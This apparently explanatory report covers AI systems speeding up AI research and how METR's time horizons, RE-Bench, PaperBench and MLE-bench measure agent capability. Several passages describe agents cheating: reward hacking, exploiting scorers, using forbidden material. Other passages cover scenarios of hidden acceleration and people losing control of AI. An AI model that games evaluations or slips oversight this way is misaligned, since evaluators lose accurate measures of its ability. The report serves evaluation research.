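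Other assumptions make the loop look stronger. The 9% is an average, and the gain per point has probably risen as models improved. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, it would be about 17% per point over those 8, which is above the 15% threshold. The threshold is also lower if r is higher, and Ho and Whitfill's range for r puts it between about 8% and 13%. Combining their highest value of r with the fourfold gain would already put the loop just over the threshold. That combination is probably too generous, but it shows that the loop falls short of being self-sustaining by only a small margin.

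In a METR (2026) note, two researchers who co-wrote the paper called the calibration "very loose" and said it was meant as a first draft. They think the most uncertain link is how much the search for better algorithms speeds up as models improve. They found none of the evidence for bottlenecks overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The calibration also leaves out a financial feedback loop, in which better models earn more revenue and attract more investment, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to work more slowly than the software loop, but it could make up for some weakness in the software loop.

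Some evidence also suggests that agents run out of ideas quickly. In a METR test that the paper describes, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending more on people kept producing gains for longer.

Cunningham and colleagues think AI is likely to cause growth spurts, in which progress speeds up for a while and then slows. For example, if two processes each use half the compute in a training run and AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient, the compute needed for the run falls by almost half, and further work on that process saves almost nothing. The researchers expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model. A spurt could also be confined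 to coding, mathematics and other tasks with automatic checks or clear standards, while abilities that matter more to the rest of the economy improve at the old pace.

### Why experts disagree

Chan and colleagues are more worried than that calibration might suggest. They think AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and perhaps all of it. They also describe an intelligence explosion through software alone as consistent with the existing evidence, which they admit is preliminary and sometimes mixed. The group includes senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, who have direct knowledge of the work but whose companies benefit from the belief that their systems are this capable. Chan and colleagues agree that productivity gains have not reached the threshold. They believe newer systems are approaching it, but they cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so their paper is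 not independent evidence that the loop is strengthening.

The CSET workshop, which took place in July 2025, helps to explain why evidence has not settled the question. Participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to highly automated research and very advanced AI, or slower progress that would level off much earlier. They often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation proceeds, and the organisers described four of these:

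- **Explosion.** AI does an increasing share of the research, each gain speeds up the next, and bottlenecks give way soon after they appear.
- **Fizzle.** AI does an increasing share of the research, but the results are not enough to keep the gains compounding, and abilities level off fairly early.
- **Amdahl's law.** AI takes over some activities, such as writing code, but not others, such as devising research programmes. Progress stays at a manageable pace.
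- **Expanding pie.** Researchers keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. Progress may be very fast, but people remain central to it.

In the early stages, these four would look much the same from outside a company, with AI doing more of the work every month in each.

People on each side can also explain away evidence that seems to favour the other. If an agent struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expect slow progress see a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expect fast progress blame poor tools and predict that better ones will solve the problem. If AI takes over more and more tasks, those who expect fast progress think these gains will speed up the automation of the rest, while those who expect slow progress may think companies have simply automated the tasks that are easiest to describe and check. The organisers concluded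 that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out.

This is a serious problem for early warning. Full automation would require AI to choose research directions, and tests may show little progress on such tasks until shortly before full automation arrives. The organisers suggested watching how quickly AI moves from engineering to running experiments to proposing them, and whether people at AI companies keep taking on new kinds of work that AI cannot do. Those signs would distinguish between the four pictures better than the amount of code AI writes.

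Participants also disagreed about what would happen outside AI companies once AI research is fully automated. Some found it obvious that an AI able to do AI research would be good at most other things. Others thought it would need a lot of new data for each field, or slow trial and error in the physical world. In that case, the largest effects of automated research would come later, which might give governments time to respond.

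### Why speed is itself a risk

Faster progress would bring the dangers of AI sooner and leave people less time to deal with each of them. METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max looked six months ahead. At ten times the speed, the same progress would take about 18 days. A company that found a problem in one model might train the next before anyone understood the cause. Chan and colleagues point out that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up, so work on them would have to begin before an intelligence explosion.

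Automation could also leave people unable to follow the research. CSET's participants expected highly automated research to produce fewer results that people can understand, and competition between companies to leave less time for checking them. Researchers who no longer do the work may lose the skill to spot its mistakes. Chan and colleagues add that using AI systems to oversee other AI systems is still an unsolved problem. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of their co-authors, called for "extreme caution" in a post that month and warned that AI was becoming harder for people to understand and control, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that full self-improvement, in which systems could build their own successors, might raise the risk of people losing control.

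Much of this could happen out of public view. If research sped up, the gap between the models that AI companies use internally and those they have released could widen. CSET's organisers described a scenario in which progress accelerates enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to act outside the company. According to Chan and colleagues, current reporting rules either do not properly cover companies' use of AI in their own research or do not specify what companies must measure.

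AI could also speed up safety research and defences. Chan and colleagues think that defenders might keep pace in cybersecurity, where attack and defence are both mostly digital. They are less hopeful about biology. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person.

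## METR's time horizon and how it is estimated

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of agents' ability on long tasks. To estimate it, METR has people and agents attempt the same tasks. METR uses the people's times to set each task's length and the agents' repeated attempts to calculate its success rate, then finds the horizon from a curve relating length to success rate.

METR chose task length as its scale partly because of how agents fail. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the measure, METR observed that agents often seem to have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together. METR also wanted a scale that would outlast any one benchmark. GPT-2, from 2019, scores zero on tests that suit current models, and the tests it could partly pass are trivial for current models. Human completion time can cover both kinds of test,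 because people take two seconds on some tasks and two days on others.

### The tasks

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks from three sources:

- 97 came from HCAST, a METR collection of software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours.
- 7 came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, each with a length of eight hours.
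- 66 were new single-step tasks that take between one and 30 seconds, which METR added so that it could measure models from before 2023.

The shortest tasks are like quiz questions, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. In a nine-minute task, the agent has to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. In a task of about an hour, the agent has to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from examples. In one eight-hour task, the agent has to speed up a program for testing trading strategies, so that the program runs 30 times faster on a graphics chip and still does the same things.

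Every task has a clear goal and an automatic scorer. When the score is a number instead of a pass or fail, METR counts anything above a human-level threshold as a success. For the RE-Bench problems, the threshold is the average score of people who worked on them for seven to nine hours.

METR also requires each task to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem that only makes sense to someone who remembers the earlier ones. METR gives less weight to tasks that are close variants of one another, so that nine variants count as three tasks.

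### Timing people

METR pays software engineers, machine-learning engineers and cybersecurity specialists to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. These workers have about five years of relevant experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the completion times of successful attempts, which limits the effect of one slow person. If one person finishes in two hours and another in eight, the length is four hours, whereas an ordinary average would give five.

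For the 2025 paper, METR collected more than 800 attempts by people, which took 2,529 hours. They succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the very short tasks but only 286 of 558 at the longer ones. Researchers estimated the length of 21 HCAST tasks themselves. According to METR's current results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR uses expert estimates or times from quality checks of the task when it lacks reliable human times.

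### Running the agents

METR first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then tests the model on a separate, larger set, so that it does not tune the scaffold to the tasks used for the estimate. The agent gets six independent attempts at each task (the 2025 paper used eight), within limits on time and the amount of text it can produce.

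Afterwards, METR checks whether the limit was generous enough and looks for reward hacking. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, several people review them, and METR changes the score where necessary. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks, partly because the testing software breaks or a task turns out to be faulty.

### Fitting the curve

METR then has a length and a success rate for every task. It fits this formula to them:

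p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. The function σ turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the agent's results. Because the formula uses logarithms, p depends on the ratio of t to h, so going from a one-hour task to a two-hour task changes the bracket by the same amount as going from four hours to eight.

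METR's first figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from December 2025, show what the curve implies. METR put the model's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. (AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the METR researchers behind the method, rounds the first figure to 4 hours 50 minutes.) These two points are enough to recover the whole curve:

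1. The ratio of 4 hours 49 minutes to 27 minutes is 10.7, which is about 3.4 doublings.
2. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. At 50% the odds are even and the logarithm is 0.
3. The slope is 1.39 divided by 3.42, or about 0.41 per doubling. Each doubling of a task's length therefore cuts the odds of success by about a third.

An eight-hour task is 0.73 doublings longer than the 50% horizon. Multiplying by the slope gives −0.30, and σ turns that into 43%. The same calculation for other lengths gives:

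| Length of task for a skilled person | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 24 hours | 28% |

Opus 4.5's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so the model has a fair chance at tasks far beyond its horizon and regularly fails tasks well short of it. The slow fall also makes the horizon very sensitive to small changes in the success rate. If the model had succeeded 55% of the time on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes, instead of 50%, the same slope would put its horizon at nearly seven hours. Its 80% horizon was almost 11 times shorter than its 50% horizon, compared with four to six times shorter for the models in the 2025 paper, so the same small change in success rate would move its horizon further than theirs.

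To get a trend, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the date the developer announced the model and fits a straight line. It estimates the uncertainty by repeating the calculation 10,000 times, each time on a random sample of task families, tasks and runs from its data.

### What the number does not mean

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works on them. The agents METR tests are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, because they often write a program in one go and look up less.

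A two-hour time horizon also does not mean that the agent has an even chance at every two-hour task. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time horizon does not show which of these groups a particular task belongs to.

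An agent with an eight-hour horizon also cannot do a day of an employee's work. METR's human testers, whom it compares to new hires or freelancers, come to each task with no background, whereas an employee knows the code, the colleagues and the reasons for past decisions. Most jobs also include work that no program can score. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but the trend over time was similar for messier and cleaner tasks.

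METR's staff have repeated these warnings as the chart has spread. The journalist Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx, of METR's technical staff, as saying that people read too much into the chart in many ways.

### From seven months to three

METR first published the paper in March 2025 and later added OpenAI's o3, which came out that April. In the updated version, horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. They doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizons doubled every 204 days.

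Kwa and colleagues were more confident in this rate than in any single model's horizon. Tasks of the same length vary widely in how hard they are for AI, so a suite that happens to contain easier ones raises every model's horizon together, which shifts the trend line up without changing its slope.

There were already hints of faster growth. The horizon of o3 was well above the trend line, and the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the slower trend to a horizon of one working month (167 hours) and got a central estimate of mid-2029. The faster trend gave an estimate of 2027, but they had little confidence in it because it depended on only seven models.

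METR's first problem was a shortage of long tasks. Most of the tasks that determined the original estimates took people eight hours or less (METR, *February 2026 progress report*, 2026), so a model with a five-hour horizon was already near the top of the range. In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This narrowed the confidence intervals for recent models considerably.

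It also changed the estimated horizons of models that had stayed the same. GPT-5's rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, an increase of more than 50%, and Opus 4.5's rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. METR attributed such changes mainly to the different tasks and to random variation between runs, so a single estimate depends heavily on which tasks METR chose.

The new suite gave a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, close to the original result, but 89 days since 2024. Horizons grow about 3.6-fold in a year at the first rate and about 17-fold at the second.

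On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps the numbers in a fitted formula from becoming too large. The correction lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Such a penalty mostly affects β, the slope of the curve. If the penalty is too strong, the curve becomes too flat, and for a model that solves most of the suite, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. For example, if a model succeeds on 70% of one-hour tasks, its horizon is about 3.2 hours with a slope of 0.5 per doubling of task length, and about 4.3 hours with a slope of 0.4.

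### The top of the suite

METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. This was twice the previous leader's estimate. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, noted that METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent acceleration could have been due to chance. David Rein of METR had warned on Twitter: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

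The interval is so wide because METR needs failures as well as successes to locate the 50% point. If an agent solves many of the longest tasks, METR has few failures to work with. It then has to extend the curve past most of its data, where a small change in slope changes the estimate by many hours.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time horizon page, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite. The page still had no values for several other recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models, since it has limited staff and publishes only estimates it can stand behind.

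The METR researcher who had revised her forecasts in February expected this, and wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her colleagues might struggle to create software tasks that could measure the true horizons through the end of the year. Agents had already done some very well-specified projects that would take people weeks or months, such as writing a web browser or a compiler. Their work had flaws but was better than one would expect from their measured horizons.

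### Scoring an agent that cheats

In June 2026, METR gave three values for the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how runs in which the model cheated were scored. METR did not consider the figures robust.

How an evaluator counts cheating can greatly change the estimated horizon. Suppose an agent attempts a task six times, solves it honestly twice, fails twice, and gets a passing score twice by exploiting the scorer. Its success rate is 33% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those runs, and 67% if the evaluator counts them as successes. If every task had this pattern and the curve had the same slope as Opus 4.5's, counting cheating as success would give a horizon almost 11 times as long as counting it as failure.

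None of the rules for scoring cheating runs is clearly right. A cheating run doesn't show whether the agent could have solved the task honestly, so counting it as a failure may understate the agent's ability, while counting it as a success gives the agent credit for work it didn't do. Agents probably cheat more on tasks they find hard, so discarding cheating runs would probably overstate their ability. The choice of rule makes little difference unless cheating is common. Better reviewing can't fully solve the problem, because reviewers can establish that an agent cheated but not what it would have done otherwise.

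### The November 2026 update

METR published its next large revision on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research, which they also describe in the title as "getting harder to measure". The update keeps the time horizon but adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier suites, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models did worse than people on the tasks that required judgement.

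The exponential trend continued on tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information as reporting that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold per year. This account is second-hand, but the two figures fit METR's earlier results reasonably well. The increase from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 to 40 hours for a model released in September 2026 is about 4.5 doublings in 17 months, or one every 3.8 months.

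The original chart showed a doubling time of seven months, not the four months given in both articles. Rates of three to four months come from later data. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about half that of the 2025 paper's trend, but longer than the 89 days METR reported in January. The March correction, the new tasks or a real slowdown could explain the difference from January, and one doubling time is not enough to tell which.

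The main published values are listed below in order. Those for GPT-2 and o3 come from Kwa and colleagues, most of the others from Lee, and the last two from METR and Faisal. METR obtained the values with different versions of the suite, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little.

| Model | Year | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
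| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 2024 | 40 minutes |
| o3 | 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours (5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

### Whose hours?

Every value in that table depends on how long METR's human testers took. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that these testers were an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of the researchers' own peers, and concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing of substance. The sample is small. In the 2025 paper, the longer tasks that people had completed averaged about three and a half successful attempts each. METR describes the testers as skilled professionals, mostly graduates of highly ranked universities, which addresses doubts about their competence but not Witkin's complaint that they were unrepresentative.

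METR's time horizon depends heavily on whose completion times are used to estimate it. METR had contractors and the regular maintainers of its software do the same fixes, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer. A task that takes a contractor two hours could take someone who knows the code 7 to 24 minutes. Agents succeeded about as often as the contractors' times predicted, but less often than the maintainers' times predicted. An AI company that reads a two-hour horizon as two hours of its own engineers' work could therefore overestimate the agent by a factor of ten.

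Another bias works in the opposite direction, because METR averages the times of only the successful human attempts, and about half of the attempts at longer tasks failed. If one person solves a task in three hours and two others give up after ten, METR records three hours, although a typical tester would need much longer. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that accounting for the failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

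The same reanalysis estimated how much errors in human times could affect the results. Testers differ widely in speed, and if METR's whole group were too fast or too slow by the typical gap between two people, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the November rate of growth, that is a little over four months of progress. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis is a blog post whose author had AI write nearly all the code, so it deserves some caution, but the stable doubling time makes sense, because doubling every human time would double every horizon and leave the slope of the line unchanged.

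This defence fails if the error grows or shrinks with the length of the task. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people, which ErnestScribbler could not test. In that case the longest tasks would look shorter than they are, recent models would get horizons that are too low, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows. He asked METR for the data needed to test this.

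### When nobody has done the task

Estimated times carry the same risk, as Kwa and colleagues found when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for which annotators had estimated how long an engineer would need. Horizons on that benchmark doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks with the models of 2024. This was probably because the annotators had underestimated how long the easiest tasks take, at least compared with the times of METR's contractors, which made the older, weaker models look worse than they were and the growth look faster.

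METR estimated only 21 task lengths in its original suite, so errors in those estimates could have a limited effect. The November update relies much more on estimates because the tasks it adds would take people the longest. If METR overestimated those lengths, the newest models' horizons would be too long and the doubling time too short, and underestimates would have the opposite effect.

Timing people on all the new tasks would be very expensive. Three attempts at each of 30 tasks that take 80 hours would require 7,200 hours of skilled work, nearly three times what METR collected for the whole 2025 paper, and many of those attempts would fail. METR probably can't avoid estimating how long people would take on tasks this long, but this makes a figure like "a working week" much less certain than "110 minutes".

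### The shape of the curve

METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship between human time and AI difficulty from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Plotted against the logarithm of human time, difficulty rises in a nearly straight line over most of the range but is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 30-minute task is therefore hardly more difficult for a model than a 3-minute one, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, adds much more difficulty.

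GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes in 2023 and o1's was 40 minutes at the end of 2024. Some of that tenfold growth probably came from crossing the flat stretch rather than from greater ability. The growth since o1 is more reliable because it took place where the line is nearly straight again. The 80% horizons are less reliable. Opus 4.5's is 27 minutes, inside the flat stretch, where a slight change in the success rate can move the horizon by many minutes.

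Fithian's horizons also predicted held-out results better than METR's. He does not reject the measure, but recommends reading it alongside plots of how well human completion time tracks difficulty, especially as task suites grow to include longer ones. The November update, six weeks later, has an appendix on time-horizon diagnostics.

METR also fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons over time, which assumes exponential growth. For models up to March 2025, METR found that this fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic trend. It rejects an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing and because the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different ceilings. That sensitivity is a good reason not to publish a ceiling, but it isn't evidence that there is none. A single exponential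 since 2019 also fits less well than it did, because horizons have grown much faster since 2024.

### Why 50%?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, objects to the use of a 50% success rate. When Mythos Preview reached the top of the task suite, the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that it had "broken" the chart. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, called this a red herring, because the same tasks still left plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95% success. He considers reliability the main weakness of such models, and a chart of 50% success does not address it.

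He is right that METR still has room to measure horizons at 80% success. If the ratio between Mythos Preview's 50% and 80% horizons were the same as Opus 4.5's, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would go with an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half, well inside the range that METR can measure. The curve for Opus 4.5 also supports his point about reliability. When extended to higher success rates, it gives a horizon of about two minutes at 95% and about seven seconds at 99%.

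METR does not report those last two figures because they are not believable as measurements. At 99%, a single faulty task or a slightly different fitting method would change the estimate completely. To measure a 99% horizon well, METR would need many more tasks, and very short ones, which are hard to design and hard to time people on. It argues that the 50% and 80% horizons have risen at very similar rates, so it expects the horizon at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, but nobody has measured this. The 80% horizon is a better guide than the 50% one to the risk of an escape, in which an agent may not get to retry a failed step.

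## Research engineering tests against human experts

A time horizon depends on whether an agent passed or failed each task. Other tests record how far people and agents get on the same open-ended problem as they spend more time or money on it. The problems come from research engineering, the practical side of AI research, which includes writing training code, running experiments and making models faster or more accurate. The scores can rise gradually, so they can show the point at which agents fall behind experts.

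### RE-Bench and the crossing

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which METR published in November, has seven machine-learning tasks and includes 71 eight-hour attempts at them by 61 experts. According to *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a later OpenAI test, most of the tasks have a scoring function that perfectly measures the current solution. A person or an agent can therefore make a change, check the score and keep whatever helps. The agents were compared with experts who could use the AI assistants of the time.

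The best agents scored higher than the experts when each had two hours, but the experts were ahead with 32 hours. Since the attempts lasted eight hours, the 32-hour human result must combine several of them. One person working on the same solution for all 32 hours might have scored even higher.

The crossing matters because a two-hour test alone would have wrongly suggested that agents also beat experts over 32 hours. METR (2026) explains the reversal with what it calls an apple-picking model. An agent picks the low apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the higher ones, so sending it round the orchard again gains little. A person is slower but can climb, so in this model agents do better than people at small budgets and worse at large ones. Earlier work by other agents also leaves less for the next agent to find, while earlier work by people does not change how an agent compares with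 a person.

In July 2026 METR still considered this a good description of agents, though its examples were RE-Bench and PaperBench. If the crossing disappeared, people would not be the better buy at any budget. METR writes that if this held across all the work of building the most advanced models, AI research would be automated by many definitions, including those in several companies' safety policies.

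Current RE-Bench results are less informative than the original ones about how agents compare with people over longer periods. METR added the tasks to its time-horizon suite, which scores them as pass or fail. In system cards for models such as Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, companies also compare scores on AI research tests with a fixed human threshold. An agent can pass an eight-hour threshold and still do worse than people when both have 32 hours.

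### Replicating research papers

PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, tests whether agents can replicate 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. The agent receives the paper and some clarifications from the paper's authors, and must write all the code from scratch. It may browse the internet but not look at the authors' code. OpenAI's monitor detected agents using forbidden material in 10 of 646 runs, and those runs scored zero.

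To grade a submission, evaluators first copy the agent's code to a clean machine and run it, so that the agent can't simply type in the results it was supposed to obtain. Then an AI judge checks the submission against a rubric, which OpenAI wrote with one of the paper's authors. The rubric breaks each paper into small requirements that are either met or not, with 8,316 across the 20 papers. They cover the code, whether experiments ran, and whether the results match the paper. Each requirement has a weight. If a paper has two main results with weights of 3 and 1, an agent that meets half of the requirements for the first and all of those for the second scores (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 4, or 62.5%.

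An expert would need tens of hours to grade one attempt, while the AI judge costs about $66. On attempts that people had also graded, the judge's agreement score was 0.83, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0.49. The judge is accurate enough to rank models, but Starace and colleagues acknowledge that it is less accurate than an expert and does not always give the same attempt the same grade.

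At launch, the best agent used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four models scored under 10%. Most models stopped early, claiming that they had finished or had met a problem they couldn't solve. When the researchers changed the scaffold to remove the option to stop and told the agents to work in small steps, o1 rose to 24.4% and Claude fell to 16.1%.

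For the human comparison, eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning made three attempts at each of four papers. On the three papers with full data, people scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, and o1 scored 26.6%. o1 led early on, but its score hardly improved after the first hour, and people overtook it after about 24 hours.

That comparison favours the people, who worked on the papers they felt most confident about. Only the best of the three attempts at each paper continued after the first week, so their 41.4% is a best-of-three score, while o1's score is an average over repeated runs. A typical PhD student would have beaten o1 by less, or perhaps not at all.

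Current performance on PaperBench is harder to establish because a full run is expensive. Starace and colleagues put the cost for o1 at about $8,000, plus grading. They also released a cheaper version that grades the code without running it, which later work has used. *What Makes AI Research Replicable* (2025), for example, used a small subset of the code-only version and stopped its agents after an hour. With the same scaffold, o1 scored 43.4% on the code-only test and 24.4% on the full one, so comparing the code-only score with the 41.4% for people would wrongly suggest that o1 had matched them.

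The original code for almost all the papers is online, and newer models may have learned from it, so a high score today would be weaker evidence than one in 2025. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) extends replication from AI research to other scientific disciplines.

### Kaggle contests

Kaggle is a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model from a set of data. For *MLE-bench*, another OpenAI test, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) turned 75 past contests into tasks for agents, choosing from 5,673 the ones that resemble modern machine-learning work. An agent gets the description and data, has 24 hours and one graphics chip, and submits its predictions. The evaluators then check where the agent would have ranked among the original contestants.

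The main score is the share of attempts that would have won a medal. Bronze requires a top 10% finish in contests with at least 1,000 teams but only a top 40% finish in contests with fewer than 250, so a medal sometimes means only that the agent beat most of a small field. The agents can also use newer methods than the original entrants could.

The best agent at launch combined OpenAI's o1-preview with a scaffold designed for Kaggle, and won medals in 16.9% of attempts. Counting the best of eight attempts at each contest raised this to 34.1%. The scaffold mattered as much as the model. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with the Kaggle scaffold but in only 0.8% with a general-purpose scaffold. Giving GPT-4o 100 hours instead of 24 with the Kaggle scaffold raised its medal rate only to 11.8%.

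A year later, *The FM Agent* (2025) reported medals in 43.56% of tasks on the full set, including gold in 22.67%. These are its developers' own figures. *EurekAgent* (2026) reported 85.71%, but this isn't comparable because it represents six medals from single attempts at seven contests. One more failure would have lowered it to 71%. The seven contests came from the easiest part of the benchmark, where an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, not counting training time.

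Models may also have memorised solutions, since contest winners often publish them. Chan and colleagues found no sign that this had helped GPT-4o. The model did no better on contests it seemed familiar with, and it scored about the same when they rewrote the descriptions to disguise the contests. They made no such claim about later models.

### A 52-fold speed-up

Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the original code 4 times faster.

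Anthropic calls this superhuman, but only for optimising steps within a clearly defined experiment. By Amdahl's law, if researchers spent a tenth of their time on this kind of optimisation, an agent that did it instantly would make research overall only about 1.1 times faster.

The gain also depends on how slow the code was to begin with. A 52-fold speed-up is possible only if the original program wasted nearly all of its running time. Companies have already removed most of the obvious waste from the code for their largest training runs, so an agent would find much less to improve there. The human figure gives only the time a person needs for a 4-fold gain, not how much faster the same person could make the code in a week.

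Performance on other research tasks may not have improved at the same rate. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists a language-model training task, possibly the same one, among six tasks in an internal research suite. The others include time-series forecasting, building a compiler and teaching a four-legged robot by trial and error.

### The expenditure horizon

METR's next measure starts from code that people have already worked hard to improve, and it counts all effort in money. An agent's expenditure horizon on a problem is the budget at which the agent and a person would make equal progress. The agent would make more progress than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

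METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in the shortest time on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, volunteers cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes in 82 steps. Some of their ideas turned out to be useful far beyond the contest. The Muon optimizer, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training, began there, and developers later used it to train large models such as Kimi K2. METR measured the horizon as follows:

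1. **Price human progress.** Two leading contributors estimated that six of their improvements, which together gave a 9.8% speed-up, took them 142 hours. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every improvement from the code, then raised those estimates because they were lower than the contributors' own. Both methods gave roughly 14 to 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, METR rounded this to $2,500 per 1%.
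2. **Run the agents.** Six models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, each started from the 78th record, a training time of about 86 seconds. They had 32 chips and could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of both the model and its experiments.
3. **Recheck the gains.** Training times vary from run to run, so a lucky run can look like an improvement. METR reran each solution that claimed progress at least 40 times.
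4. **Find the crossing.** Claude Opus 4.8's horizon was $3,300. At $2,500 per 1%, that is what a person would need to spend for a speed-up of about 1.3%.

The recheck removed all of GPT-5's and Opus 4.1's apparent progress, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. By the end of their runs, Opus 4.8 had made the training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster, which METR equates to one or two human contributions.

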